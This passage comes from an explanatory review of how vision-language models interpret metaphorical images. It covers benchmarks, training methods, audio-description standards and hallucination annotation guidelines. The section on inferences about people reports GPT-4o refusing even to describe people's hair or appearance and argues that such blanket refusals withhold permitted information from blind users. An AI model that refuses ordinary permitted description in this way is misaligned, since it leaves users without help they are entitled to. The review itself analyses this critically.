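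To check the judge, sixteen people scored answers about 50 images. For each answer, Zhang and Niu dropped the highest and lowest human scores and averaged the rest. GPT-4o's score was within one point of that average 95.7% of the time. They acknowledge that this shows only rough agreement. A judge that always gave a 3 would also be within one point of every average from 2 to 4. The people also saw the reference explanation before scoring, so they judged how well each answer matched it. Dropping the extreme scores then removed some of the remaining disagreement.

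### How often models are too literal

Experts sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers on CII-Bench by cause. Only 12% came from superficial reasoning, while 25% came from over-inference, mostly when GPT-4o chose a grand, abstract option over a narrower correct one. The largest share, 36%, came from overlooking part of the picture, more often its text than its imagery. GPT-4o could often answer correctly when asked directly about what it had overlooked. In a similar analysis on II-Bench, surface-level interpretation accounted for 15% of the older GPT-4V's errors.

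So models gave overly literal answers less often than the usual complaint about them suggests, at least in this format. Multiple choice probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because a model that would otherwise have listed the objects in the image has to pick one of the meanings offered.

On CII-Bench, asking models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of 16 of the 18 models, in one case from 60.9% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that the affected models often reinterpreted questions they had first answered correctly. Telling models whether an image's mood was positive or negative raised most of their scores, but partly because it let them rule out options with the wrong mood.

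### Training on true-false answers

*MetaphorStar* starts from the idea that models already have the ability to interpret such images but seldom use it. To bring it out, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The model first describes the image, then analyses its meaning, and finally answers true or false. The reward is

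R = 0.5 × (accuracy) + 0.5 × (format)

where accuracy depends only on the final answer and format on whether the output has the required structure. The model writes five answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose all five are well formed but only two are correct. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.245. The correct answers get an advantage of +1.2 and the others −0.8, so training shifts the model towards the reasoning that led to the correct ones. If all five are correct, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

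This reward does not depend on whether the description is accurate, so a model that invents an object and then reaches the correct answer gets the same reward as one that reaches it from an accurate description.

The gains were large. The table shows scores on the 50-image tests, with free explanations scored from 1 to 5. The two MetaphorStar models are trained versions of the Qwen models above them.

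| Model | True-false | Multiple choice | Free explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| MetaphorStar-7B | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56% | 62% | 3.08 |
| MetaphorStar-32B | 74% | 78% | 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |

MetaphorStar-32B beats Gemini on multiple choice by only one question. Its improvement over the untrained models is much more convincing, although some of it may come from learning how II-Bench's writers think, since the training and test images both come from there. The paper also gives the number of II-Bench images as 1,434, which is the number of questions. If each question was treated as a separate image when the data was split, some images could be in both the training and test sets.

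Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a step before the reinforcement learning, in which the model was trained to imitate 984 explanations written by Claude. Of the training methods they compared on the 7B model, this one gave the highest score for free explanation, 3.66, but only 28% on multiple choice. They argue that GPT-4o, which judged the explanations, scored long answers with contradictory viewpoints as if they were thorough. That is plausible, but it also casts some doubt on MetaphorStar-32B's score of 3.94, which came from the same judge. And when a picture has several valid readings, an answer that gives more than one may deserve a higher score.

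### Did learning metaphor improve other reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues also report that the training improved general visual reasoning. Across ten tests of mathematics, logic and other visual problems, the 7B and 32B models each gained about 3 points on average, and a 3B model gained 1. The researchers suggest that interpreting a metaphor exercises the same kind of multi-step, abstract reasoning that these tests require.

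The largest gain was on MMMU, a university-level test, where the 32B model rose from 33.6% to 49.8%. Before training, it had scored well below the smaller 7B and 3B models (42.0% and 42.3%), which is odd, so the training may have fixed a problem with how it answered that particular test. Without MMMU, the 32B model's average gain falls to about 1.4 points.

Even where the gains are real, the metaphors may not have caused them, because the training also included plain visual statements and practice in reasoning before answering. Training a second model in the same way on factual statements alone would show whether the metaphors added anything.

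The training barely changed the models' scores on hallucination tests. On POPE, the three models gained between 0.1 and 0.6 points. On HallusionBench, the 7B and 32B models lost 1.8 and 1.4 points, while the 3B model gained 0.2. Learning to look for hidden meanings therefore didn't make these models noticeably more likely to report objects that weren't there.

### Supplying the missing context

Zhang and Niu give a different explanation for the failures. A model may be able to interpret a picture once it has the right background knowledge, but not bring that knowledge to mind. They express this as

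p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

where x is the image, y is a reading of it, and c is a possible piece of background, such as the frog prince story. The sum runs over every possible c. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model interprets a comic correctly 90% of the time when it considers the right background and 30% of the time otherwise. If it considers the right background in one case out of five, it will be correct 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If it does so in four cases out of five, that rises to 78%, with no improvement in its ability to interpret.

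The LAD method tries to supply the background without any training. The model describes the image and reduces the description to seven keywords for its emotion, subject area and rhetorical devices. From these it writes five questions about background and rates its confidence in answering each. It answers those with high ratings and searches the web for the rest. It then ranks the answers by relevance, condenses the best three into a summary, and processes the image again with that summary.

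With LAD, the small model GPT-4o-mini rose from 63.5% to 81.2% on the full II-Bench and from 35.6% to 53.8% on CII-Bench. Zhang and Niu excluded the benchmarks' own pages from the search results, but they can't rule out that the model found discussions of the same pictures elsewhere, such as a forum post explaining the joke, which would give it more than background. They also haven't tried giving a model the summary for a different picture, which would show whether the summary's content matters or any extra text would help.

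### Unused ability or missing knowledge?

The two explanations overlap. Zhang and Niu count as "missing" both facts a model never learned and conventions it knows but doesn't use, and the second kind is close to MetaphorStar's dormant ability. The two papers also have the same first two authors, and one of them, Chenhao Zhang, worked on both benchmarks. The two remedies therefore look more like the work of one research programme than a dispute between rival groups.

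LAD's results with and without its search stage help separate the two causes. On 50 English images, describing the picture and reasoning about it in separate steps raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 44% to 68%, and adding the search stage raised it to 74%. On 50 Chinese images, the separate steps raised accuracy only from 42% to 44%, and the search stage raised it to 52%. The model seems to have contained most of the information needed for the English images, but not for the Chinese ones. Each image counts for 2 points, though, so the gain from searching on the Chinese set is equivalent to only four images.

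The balance also depends on the model. For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on English images, the separate steps raised accuracy to 54.7%. Answering the background questions from memory raised it to 56.7%, and web access raised it to 64%.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same model to make MetaphorStar-7B, and both papers used the same 50 English images. After training, it scored 74% on multiple choice, against LAD's 64%, but LAD scored higher on free explanation, with 3.64 against 3.22. Training on true-false answers may mainly teach a model to reject wrong readings, while relevant background gives it more material for explanations. When OpenAI's built-in web search replaced LAD's search stage, GPT-4o-mini still scored higher on multiple choice than it did without any search, but its explanations got worse. Zhang and Niu suggest that isolated facts can help a model rule out wrong options without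 showing how the parts of a picture fit together.

### Have current models caught up with people?

When these benchmarks came out, the best models trailed the average person by about 15 points on II-Bench and 14 on CII-Bench. In the latest version of their paper, Zhang and Niu report that Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores 81.0% on the full II-Bench and 64.5% on the full CII-Bench, both still below human scores. The II-Bench score is almost identical to the 80.9% that Zhang and colleagues quoted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

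Other models have done better on the smaller sets of 50. Zhang and Niu tested these in September 2026.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People, average on the full benchmarks | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 54% |

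The best models therefore roughly match the average person on the Chinese questions and come close on the English ones. With only 50 questions, a score of 88% could reflect a true rate of about 76% to 94%. The people also answered the full benchmarks, and the English selection seems harder, since four of the five models tested on both did worse on the selection.

The low scores are less trustworthy. Zhang and Niu counted refusals as wrong answers, and they reached these models through a third-party service without being able to verify which versions it supplied. GPT-4o scored 52% on the English images through that service, compared with 74% in their original test. Stronger models have also come out since.

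Free-form explanation has no comparable human score. The same seven models' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 3.80 out of 5 on the English images, but GPT-4o, an older model, graded the explanations, and a person with an unusual but sound reading might not score much higher.

### When a figure of speech becomes an object

Image generators make the reverse mistake when they take a figure of speech in a prompt as a request for the object it mentions. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) call this figurative vehicle intrusion in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*. Given the prompt "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", a generator should draw an island with that outline, but it may draw a dragon. It may also draw arrows when a prompt describes birds as "black arrows".

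Ma and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the prompt does mention a dragon and the mistake is in the dragon's role. They collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and tested five generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro, on 193 of them. GPT-5.5 then scored each picture from 0 to 3 on four questions. More than 70% of the pictures got full marks for showing the right subject, and similar shares did so for forming a coherent scene and conveying the figurative meaning. Only 33.6% got full marks for keeping the vehicle from appearing as an object, and 57.9% got 0 or 1. In a separate check on 30 pictures, GPT-5.5's overall scores closely followed the average ratings of twelve people.

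A common way to score generated pictures is to turn the prompt into questions about what should be visible. Ma and colleagues used a version of this method on 200 of the pictures, and 84% got a perfect score. These scores had almost no correlation (−0.04) with the team's own scores, because a picture that wrongly includes a dragon gets credit when the question is whether there is a dragon.

Warning the generators against unsupported content didn't help with this error either, and the average mark for avoiding the vehicle fell by 0.04 points. A second method first identified the tenor and the vehicle, then told the generator to draw the island and use the dragon only for its shape. This raised the mark by 1.08 points, though some failures remained.

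Whether a visible dragon is a mistake also depends on what the picture is for. Ma and colleagues kept only prompts in which the thing the subject is compared to doesn't have to appear. That rule suits someone illustrating a novel, but an advertiser who asks for a racing car that is "a cheetah on the track" may want to see the cheetah.

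## Does the right amount of interpretation depend on who needs the description?

An accurate description can be useful to one reader and useless to another. As van Miltenburg argued in *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli* (2017), automatic image description systems did not account for pragmatic factors, the ways a situation affects what people say. Four uses of the kitchen photograph show how much the situation can matter.

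Alternative text, or alt text, is a short description of an image on a web page that screen-reading software speaks aloud for people who can't see it. If an estate agent posts the photograph, the alt text should probably cover the worktops and the windows and can leave out the glasses. If a magazine publishes it above an article on divorce, the glasses and the suitcase are the reason the editor chose it. Whoever built the page knows why the image is there, but a model that receives only the image has to guess.

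In audio description, a narrator describes what is happening on a screen or stage, usually between lines of dialogue. A describer with three seconds may have time to mention a suitcase but not to interpret it. Netflix's *Audio Description Style Guide v2.5* tells describers to consider whether a setting has a symbolic function when they decide how much detail to give it. Museum recordings leave more time for interpretation, and visitors have come to think about the object. An art student also needs interpretation, along with enough visible detail to challenge it.

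A description used as evidence, in court or in an insurance claim, should be the most cautious. Even calling a glass "overturned" may go too far, because it suggests that the glass once stood upright and something knocked it over. "One glass is lying on its side" leaves the court or insurer to decide how it got there.

### Describing only what is visible

Audio describers have argued for decades about how much to interpret. The first rule in the American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009), a draft that its committee compiled mostly from existing guides, is "what you see is what you say". A describer should say that a man is clenching his fist, not that he is furious. If he appears to die, the describer should say that his head lolls back and his eyes close, so that listeners can draw their own conclusions. The rule makes sense when a film withholds something on purpose,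 because a describer who announces "it's a dream" spoils a surprise that sighted viewers still get.

The council doesn't always follow the rule. It tells describers to check whether they have conveyed the emotion of a scene, and for works of art it asks them to include the mood or atmosphere. So "the room feels tense" would be a mistake in describing a film but might belong in the description of a painting of the same room. One possible justification is that a film's music and dialogue already convey its mood, and a painting has neither. The council also acknowledges that the guides it drew on are based on experience and generally not on scientific research.

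Critics object that nobody has defined the objectivity these rules demand. *Subjectivity and Creativity Versus Audio Description Guidelines* (2024) makes this complaint about guidelines in general, and Mazur and Chmiel give an example in *Audio Description Made to Measure*. British guidance recommended "anxiously" and "jovially" as specific, descriptive adverbs, although both name a feeling the describer has inferred. Netflix concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable but still tells describers not to be opinionated. In *Accessibility as a Conversation*, Romero-Fresco and Dangerfield (2022) present artists, most of them disabled, who make openly subjective descriptions. *When East Meets West* (2020) compared three Chinese guidelines with European ones and found that they differed mainly in how they treat objective and subjective description, with Europe moving away from a strict division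 between the two.

There is also a practical argument against strict literalness. Mazur and Chmiel quote a description of a face whose upper eyelids and brows rise while the jaw drops open. "She looks surprised" is quicker and tells the listener what a sighted viewer understands at a glance. The FCC, the American communications regulator, says audio description aims to provide an experience comparable to a sighted viewer's. Supporters of literal and interpretive description can both appeal to that aim, because sighted viewers see the raised eyebrows and recognise the surprise at almost the same moment.

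### What sighted viewers infer

Mazur and Chmiel looked for a middle course by studying how sighted people retell a film. In each of twelve language groups, 20 to 25 people watched a six-minute film without dialogue and wrote down what they had seen. In the film, a boy on a bicycle takes a basket of pears from a man picking them. The boy falls off, three other boys return his hat, and he gives each of them a pear. Later the man discovers the basket is gone.

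| Event | Neutral account | Modest interpretation | Stronger interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy gives away pears | 18.2% | To say thank you, 57.0% | Moral judgement, 2.1% |
| The boy takes the basket | 54.0% | Stealing, 42.2% | Moral judgement, 1.9% |
| The man finds it gone | 35.0% | His emotion or reaction, 41.2% | Guesses about the situation, 15.0% |

The remaining accounts left the event out. Mazur and Chmiel conclude that a describer could describe the pears as a thank-you and the man as surprised, but should probably write that the boy "takes" the basket. They propose replacing the categories "objective" and "subjective" with a scale between the two.

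These percentages show what people chose to write, which may be less than they understood. Some who wrote that the boy "takes" the basket mentioned "the stolen pears" a few lines later. Groups also differed widely, with "stealing" in 10% of the Polish accounts and 75% of the Catalan ones. Even an interpretation that most viewers share can be false. One participant suggested that the boy might have had permission to collect the basket.

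Sighted people's habits don't show what blind people want, either. In a survey that Mazur and Chmiel also report, 71% of respondents with impaired sight liked evaluative adjectives such as "beautiful", yet 54% said they did not accept subjective interpretations. These answers may not conflict, because people might not notice that such adjectives are interpretations. Fewer than half considered "attractive singer" subjective. The survey is inconclusive because it had only 18 respondents, and several of the percentages are possible only if 13 of them answered.

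*Verbalizar lo visible* (Requena-Revilla, 2026) instead separates justified interpretations, which rest on visual, symbolic or cultural elements of the work, from unjustified ones. The study applies this test to a museum's descriptions of five paintings by the Spanish artist Julio Romero de Torres. One painting shows a woman with a guitar and a knife tucked into her garter. The description calls the knife a symbol of tragedy, which Requena-Revilla accepts because it fits Andalusian culture and the artist's work. In another painting, a man kneels with a knife beside a woman lying in blood. Requena-Revilla rejects the description of him as mad with love because the scene shows violence but not the motive.

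A third case is more debatable. The museum describes the mourners around a dead girl's coffin as her relatives, and Requena-Revilla objects that nothing visible shows this. But according to the museum's own notes, the artist saw the girl in her coffin and decided to paint her surrounded by her relatives. The claim therefore has support outside the painting, and a better description would give that source. These are one researcher's judgments of the texts, so they don't show which wording blind visitors would prefer.

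### When the user can't check the picture

A sighted person who reads "the kitchen feels desolate" can look at the kitchen and disagree. *More Than Just Access* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people about generative AI, found that they were often least able to cross-check a description when they most needed one. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers by touch instead of reading a caption.

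Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether disagreement between models could substitute for checking a description by sight. Fifteen blind and low-vision people who regularly use AI descriptions each considered nine difficult images. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as maps and charts, three were poor photographs, and three called for a subjective judgement, for instance about a room's decor. Participants had four minutes per image to point out anything in the descriptions that was incorrect, speculative or an opinion.

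Each participant got a single description for three images. For three others, they got a list of nine descriptions, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the rest, they got a combined description that included the variations ("a bed or a couch") and a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
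| Claims the participants flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Incorrect claims among them | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims among them | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The other flagged claims were opinions, apart from a few irrelevant comments. Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants didn't necessarily find 4.9 times as large a share of them. They relied on inconsistency for 112 of the 118 claims, which suggests that they would usually have missed a mistake that all the models made. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

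When two models disagree on a question of taste, such as whether a room's wall decorations are harmonious, both opinions may be defensible, whereas at least one model is wrong if they read different numbers from the same chart. Six of the fifteen participants noticed differences of taste and wanted to understand them, and one welcomed getting several viewpoints at once. A tool that presents every disagreement as a warning would discourage people from using interpretations of this kind.

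The study also found that hedging can reduce trust. When participants saw a single description, five of the 24 claims they flagged were flagged because the wording sounded uncertain. One participant considered the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although the chart was among the images with the most errors. Users may therefore trust a flatly stated falsehood more than an honestly marked guess. Leaving out detail can also reduce trust, since missing detail was the reason for 13 of the 24 flags. One participant complained that the description of a medicine omitted its dosage and ingredients.

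### Inferences about people

Chen and colleagues hoped to include pictures of people, but GPT-4o refused to describe them and the other two models gave vague answers. One reason for such caution is that models learn from what people write, and people readily invent facts about strangers.

In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) examined captions from a collection of over 30,000 photographs commonly used to train captioning models. Crowdworkers wrote five captions for each photograph, and the creators of an earlier part of the collection had assumed that the captions contained only what the image showed. One photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms looking at each other. One caption says roughly that, but others say that a boss is scolding a worker or that a manager is discussing an employee's performance. Three of the five mention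 a boss or manager, but their agreement may reflect a shared stereotype more than anything in the picture.

Van Miltenburg sorted these unwarranted inferences into six types:

| Type | Example from the captions |
|---|---|
| Activity | A conversation becomes a stern lecture |
| Ethnicity | People who look Asian become Chinese or Japanese |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastens a climbing harness to have fun |
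| Relation | Older people near children become their parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop becomes a graphics designer |

The types come from browsing part of the collection for interesting patterns, so they don't show how common such captions are. Van Miltenburg did count one pattern, the marking of race or ethnicity, in the 697 pictures whose captions mention a baby. Captions marked it in three of the 66 pictures of Asian babies (about 5%), four of the 36 of Black babies (11%), and five of the 504 of white babies (1%). The first two rates are based on very few pictures, and some captions in the Asian group described the mother instead of the baby. Still, the rates fit a habit of mentioning race only when a person isn't white.

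A caption can contribute to this bias even if every word in it is true. The American Council of the Blind therefore requires describers who mention race to describe the skin colour of all the main characters. Netflix likewise asks describers to include the skin colour, hair texture and other visible traits of everyone they describe in detail, but forbids guessing at racial, ethnic or gender identity. Dicapta (2024) similarly treats physical attributes as describable, but ethnicity as the describer's own cultural interpretation.

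Stating a relationship also requires evidence from outside the image. A man and a woman standing close together could be siblings, and both the council and Netflix tell describers to state a relationship only if it is known. Naming a person carries a different risk, because a correct name can do more harm than a wrong one if it lets a stranger find that person. Naming is easier for film describers, who can usually wait until the dialogue introduces a character.

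Emotion is harder to treat with a single rule. Describing a smiling woman as "happy" makes a claim about her mind. In a film, the woman is fictional, and the director presumably meant her face to convey happiness. In a photograph of a real person, the smile might be for the camera. "She looks happy" reports the expression without claiming that she feels happy, and it is more useful to most listeners than an account of her facial muscles.

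### What OpenAI called ungrounded inference

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report on one of its first widely available models to accept images, defined ungrounded inferences as those "not justified by the information the user has provided" in the image or text. Its examples were answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" about people in pictures. When testers showed an early version of the model a picture of a woman and asked it to advise her, its advice focused on her weight.

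Read literally, the definition covers the fridge that a model adds to its description of a kitchen. But OpenAI applied the definition mainly to people and trained the model to refuse such requests. The company called this approach conservative and hoped to allow more answers in low-risk situations. A model that refused based only on the question would also withhold justified answers. For example, if a woman in a photograph is wearing firefighting gear and holding a hose, "she is probably a firefighter" is a sensible reply to a question about her job.

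The restrictions deny blind users information that sighted people can see for themselves. OpenAI had worked on a description tool with Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Nearly 200 people tested the tool at first, and 16,000 had tested it by September 2023. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of relatives who had died. OpenAI said it was designing ways for the tool to describe faces without naming anyone. It reported that the model refused requests to identify people more than 98% of the time.

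OpenAI's later *GPT-4o System Card* again lists ungrounded inference among the risks the company evaluated, with particular attention to audio. GPT-4o also refused a request from Chen and colleagues, replying that it couldn't help with "identifying or describing people in images". This refusal makes no distinction between naming a person and describing their hair colour. These cases date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may follow different rules.

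### Probable claims that a model shouldn't volunteer

OpenAI's definition asks whether the evidence justifies a claim. Even a well-supported claim can be wrong to volunteer, though, because it may harm someone if it is false or intrude on them if it is true. A simple formula can include both:

value of saying it = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h* − *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *b* is the benefit if it is true, *h* is the harm if it is false, and *c* is the drawback of raising the subject at all. The numbers below are invented.

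The claim "someone is about to travel" has a 75% probability in the earlier kitchen example. If the benefit of being right and the harm of being wrong are both 1, and there is no penalty for intrusion, the claim's value is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so it is worth making.

Suppose a company's website shows two colleagues hugging at a party, and a model writing the alt text puts the probability that they are a couple at 90%. Calling them a couple has a benefit of 1 if it is true and causes embarrassment with a harm of 4 if it is false. Announcing a private relationship to their colleagues adds a harm of 2 either way. The expected value is 0.9 − 0.4 − 2 = −1.5. Even with *p* = 1 it would be −1, although the description would then pass any confidence target. "Two people hugging" gives a blind visitor nearly everything a sighted one would get, and lets them make their own guess about the relationship.

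The answer changes if one of the two people in the photograph sends it privately and asks, "Do we look like a couple?" The harm from intrusion falls to roughly zero, and the value becomes 0.5. The same applies when a blind person asks whether they look tired in their own photograph. A policy based only on the type of claim would treat these requests the same as a curious stranger's.

### The kitchen for two users

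Suppose a model has described the kitchen like this:

> There are two wine glasses on the table, one overturned, and a suitcase by the door. Someone may be about to travel. The picture is about separation.

The first user is a blind man who has just come home and photographed his own kitchen to find out what is in it. A better description for him would be:

> There are two wine glasses on the table. One is lying on its side, and I can't tell from the photo whether it is cracked. A suitcase is standing by the door, where you could trip over it.

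The model's description now includes a possible crack because he may be about to pick up the glass, and where he could trip because he will be walking through the room. It leaves out the guess about travel because he probably has more information than the model about who is travelling. If he doesn't recognise the suitcase, its colour and size would help him more than a theory about it. The description also leaves out "The picture is about separation" because he took the picture to get information, so it has no artistic theme, and he could easily hear the sentence as a claim about his marriage.

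The second user is a blind student who is writing about the photograph as a work of art:

> The photograph shows a kitchen table with two wine glasses, one upright and one on its side. A suitcase stands by the door. The picture could be about separation, because the glasses form a pair but only one is standing, and the suitcase may mean somebody is leaving. It could also show a homecoming, although the glass on its side is harder to explain that way.

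Here the model keeps the interpretation but gives the visible evidence for it and offers a competing one. It uses "could be" to show the student that the reading is open to argument. It omits the warnings because nobody is going to touch the glass or walk past the suitcase. The possible departure is now part of the reading, so it no longer matters whether anyone really left. The visible details come first, which matches the American Council of the Blind's advice that museum guides describe a work before discussing its context. The student can then reject the model's reading and still use its description.

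## How do human annotators decide what goes beyond the image?

People who label answers for hallucination usually don't know who asked the question or why. They see an image, a question and an answer, and decide which words go beyond the image. Researchers then use these labels to test models and automatic detectors, so one line in the annotators' instructions can change a model's score.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers to questions about photographs, divided equally between Chinese, English, French and Italian. The dataset comes with its full instructions. Five vision-language models produced 18,400 of the answers. People wrote the other 1,600, of which 1,200 were corrected machine translations of the remaining 400. Each language had about twelve annotators, mostly European university students, who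 each worked through about 1,250 answers in a month. Three annotators independently judged every answer, highlighting the words they considered hallucinated and labelling each highlighted span by type of error, such as invention or mischaracterisation.

### Thailand, Paris and a lost job

The instructions tell annotators to mark anything "inaccurate, or more specific than it should be", given the image. They explain this mainly through examples.

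| Sentence in the answer | What the photograph shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a beach in Thailand" | A generic tropical beach | Mark it |
| "This is a street in Paris" | The Eiffel Tower in the background | Leave it |
| "The man is a teacher" | Nothing that makes his job clear | Mark "teacher" |
| "The man is a teacher" | He is standing in front of a class | Leave it |
| "This restaurant serves Mexican food" | No recognisable food or other sign of the cuisine | Mark "Mexican" |
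| "He looks sad because he lost his job" | A sad face and posture, a termination notice, office belongings going into a box | Leave it |

These verdicts fit a rule about probability much better than a rule about entailment. The beach could be in any of a dozen countries, while a street with the Eiffel Tower behind it is nearly always in Paris. The photograph of the sad man doesn't prove the claim about him either, since he might be sad about something else and relieved to leave the job. Annotators are still supposed to accept the whole sentence, including the "because".

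Under the paper's own stricter rule, factual claims that nobody can verify from the image are hallucinations. Taken literally, that would make naming Paris a hallucination, because the Eiffel Tower has many replicas. The one at the Paris hotel and casino in Las Vegas is about 165 metres tall, half the height of the original. Tianducheng, a housing estate in Hangzhou, China, copies Parisian streets as well as the tower, so a photograph taken there could show the replica behind a row of French-looking façades.

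"This is a street in Paris" would then be false. Often something in the picture, such as Chinese shop signs, would reveal the mistake, and an attentive annotator would mark "Paris". Without such a clue, annotators following the guidelines would leave the false sentence unmarked. They would presumably mark "This is a street in Hangzhou", which is true but has little support in the picture. Both decisions make sense if the labels measure how well the image supports a claim, but they would mislead anyone who took the labels as a measure of truth.

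The verdict also depends on what the annotator knows. Someone who has never heard of Tianducheng has no reason to look for Chinese signs. Mickus and colleagues noticed while designing the labels that whether a claim can be inferred may depend on the annotator's background. They decided against a separate category for such cases and told annotators to apply the general definition.

That definition is less helpful with interpretations because it refers to "facts" that the image doesn't support, and "the picture is about separation" arguably doesn't state a fact. But under the guidelines, annotators must also mark whatever "goes beyond what can be visually grounded", which could include any statement about what a picture means. An annotator would certainly mark "the photographer had just divorced" in a description of the kitchen, and would probably mark "someone is about to travel" unless there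 were tickets on the table. Two careful annotators could follow the same guidelines and disagree about whether to mark the separation reading.

### Hedged claims

The paper and the guidelines also seem to differ on hedges. According to the paper, annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because hedging is desirable. Under the guidelines, annotators leave the hedging phrase unmarked and then judge whether the image supports the underlying claim. These instructions agree if the paper's rule covers only the words "it looks like", but not if it covers the whole hedged statement.

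One answer in the dataset describes a fridge with containers that "likely hold yogurt or other creamy foods". If the containers are closed and unlabeled, an annotator following the guidelines would probably mark "yogurt" because the picture doesn't show what is inside. On the broader reading of the paper, the sentence is fine because "likely" makes clear that the contents are a guess.

If annotators ignore hedges, "likely hold yogurt" scores no better than "hold yogurt", so training on the labels doesn't reward a model for hedging. If they exempt every hedged statement, a model can write "the photographer has probably just divorced" without penalty. It would be better to judge whether the hedge fits the evidence. Annotators would then accept the yogurt claim, if such containers usually hold yogurt, and reject the divorce claim. But they would have to agree on how probable something must be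 to count as "likely".

*Tone Matters* (2026) uses a version of this rule, under which "appropriate uncertainty" doesn't count as hallucination. The rule is easier to apply there because the questions are about details that are missing from the image or illegible, so the researchers know in advance that any specific answer is made up.

### What the AI judge was told

Mickus and colleagues used Gemma 3, an AI model, as a judge to help choose 9,200 of the answers, because a random selection contains few errors of the rarer types. They wanted the judge's instructions to match the human ones closely, but the two define hallucination differently. Annotators mark what the image does not support, while the judge's prompt defines hallucination as text that "states information that contradicts the image". An annotator should therefore mark the photographer's divorce, but the judge should not. But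 the prompt is inconsistent, because its "invention" category includes imagined actions "unsupported by the image".

On randomly chosen answers, the judge missed many hallucinations that annotators had found. The narrower definition could explain this, but so could mistakes about what was in the picture. The judge also flagged many answers that annotators accepted, which a narrower definition can't explain. In one test, the researchers counted the judge's label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had chosen it. The judge still got only 46% to 57% of the randomly chosen answers right, depending on which model had written them, and 66% of the human-written ones.

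### How often annotators agree

On the random sample, the annotators' agreement about whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41. It was 0.46 on the answers chosen with the judge's help and 0.57 on the human-written ones. The scale is corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. With two labels, coin tosses would agree half the time, which gives

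share of pairs that agree = (1 + coefficient) / 2

A coefficient of 0.41 therefore means that about 70% of pairs of annotators agreed, and 0.57 means about 79%.

These figures also show how often all three annotators agreed. A unanimous verdict contains three agreeing pairs of annotators, while a two-to-one split contains only one. If 70% of pairs agreed, all three annotators must have agreed on about 56% of the answers. On the other 44%, one annotator disagreed with the other two about whether the answer contained any hallucination. For the human-written answers, about 68% of the verdicts must have been unanimous.

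The human-written answers should have been easy to judge, because the writers had to include one mistake of a specified type that annotators could find by looking at the picture, without searching the web. Even so, about one pair in five disagreed on whether the answer contained a hallucination. Since the mistake was there on purpose, some of this disagreement must come from people overlooking it. None of these mistakes was a doubtful interpretation, so the 0.57 is weak evidence of how well people would agree on the meaning of a painting.

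Agreement also varied by language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, and by model, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL's answers to 0.50 for Gemma 3's. When all three annotators agreed that there was a hallucination, they still often disagreed about its type, with a coefficient of 0.43 on the random sample. They mostly confused inventions with mischaracterisations. Under the guidelines, an answer that calls a taxi a bus mischaracterises the taxi, but an annotator might understandably say it invents a bus.

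Annotators found it even harder to agree on which words were wrong. In one French example, the question is what the black sheep is doing, and the answer is that it is grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked this as an invention, apparently because the photograph shows no black sheep, but one highlighted four short phrases, another two longer ones, and the third the entire answer. The overlap score is the number of characters both people marked divided by the number either marked. For the three pairs here, it is 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66. Under the guidelines, annotators should mark the fewest characters that would have to change, but there is no obvious minimum when the whole answer is about an animal that isn't there.

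*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an earlier competition on text in 14 languages, also reported high disagreement among annotators marking hallucinated spans, so the problem isn't limited to images.

### Leaving out what nobody can check

Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) avoided some of these difficulties in *HalDec-Bench* by having annotators label whole caption sentences as correct, incorrect or unknown. Annotators chose "unknown" when nobody could tell, either because an object was too small or because the sentence described something a picture can't show, such as a smell or the wind. The researchers left these sentences out of the scoring and still had about 104,000 labelled sentences. M-HalDetect, the dataset that inspired this scheme, has a separate label for analysis, and the automatic metric FaithScore also sets interpretive statements aside.

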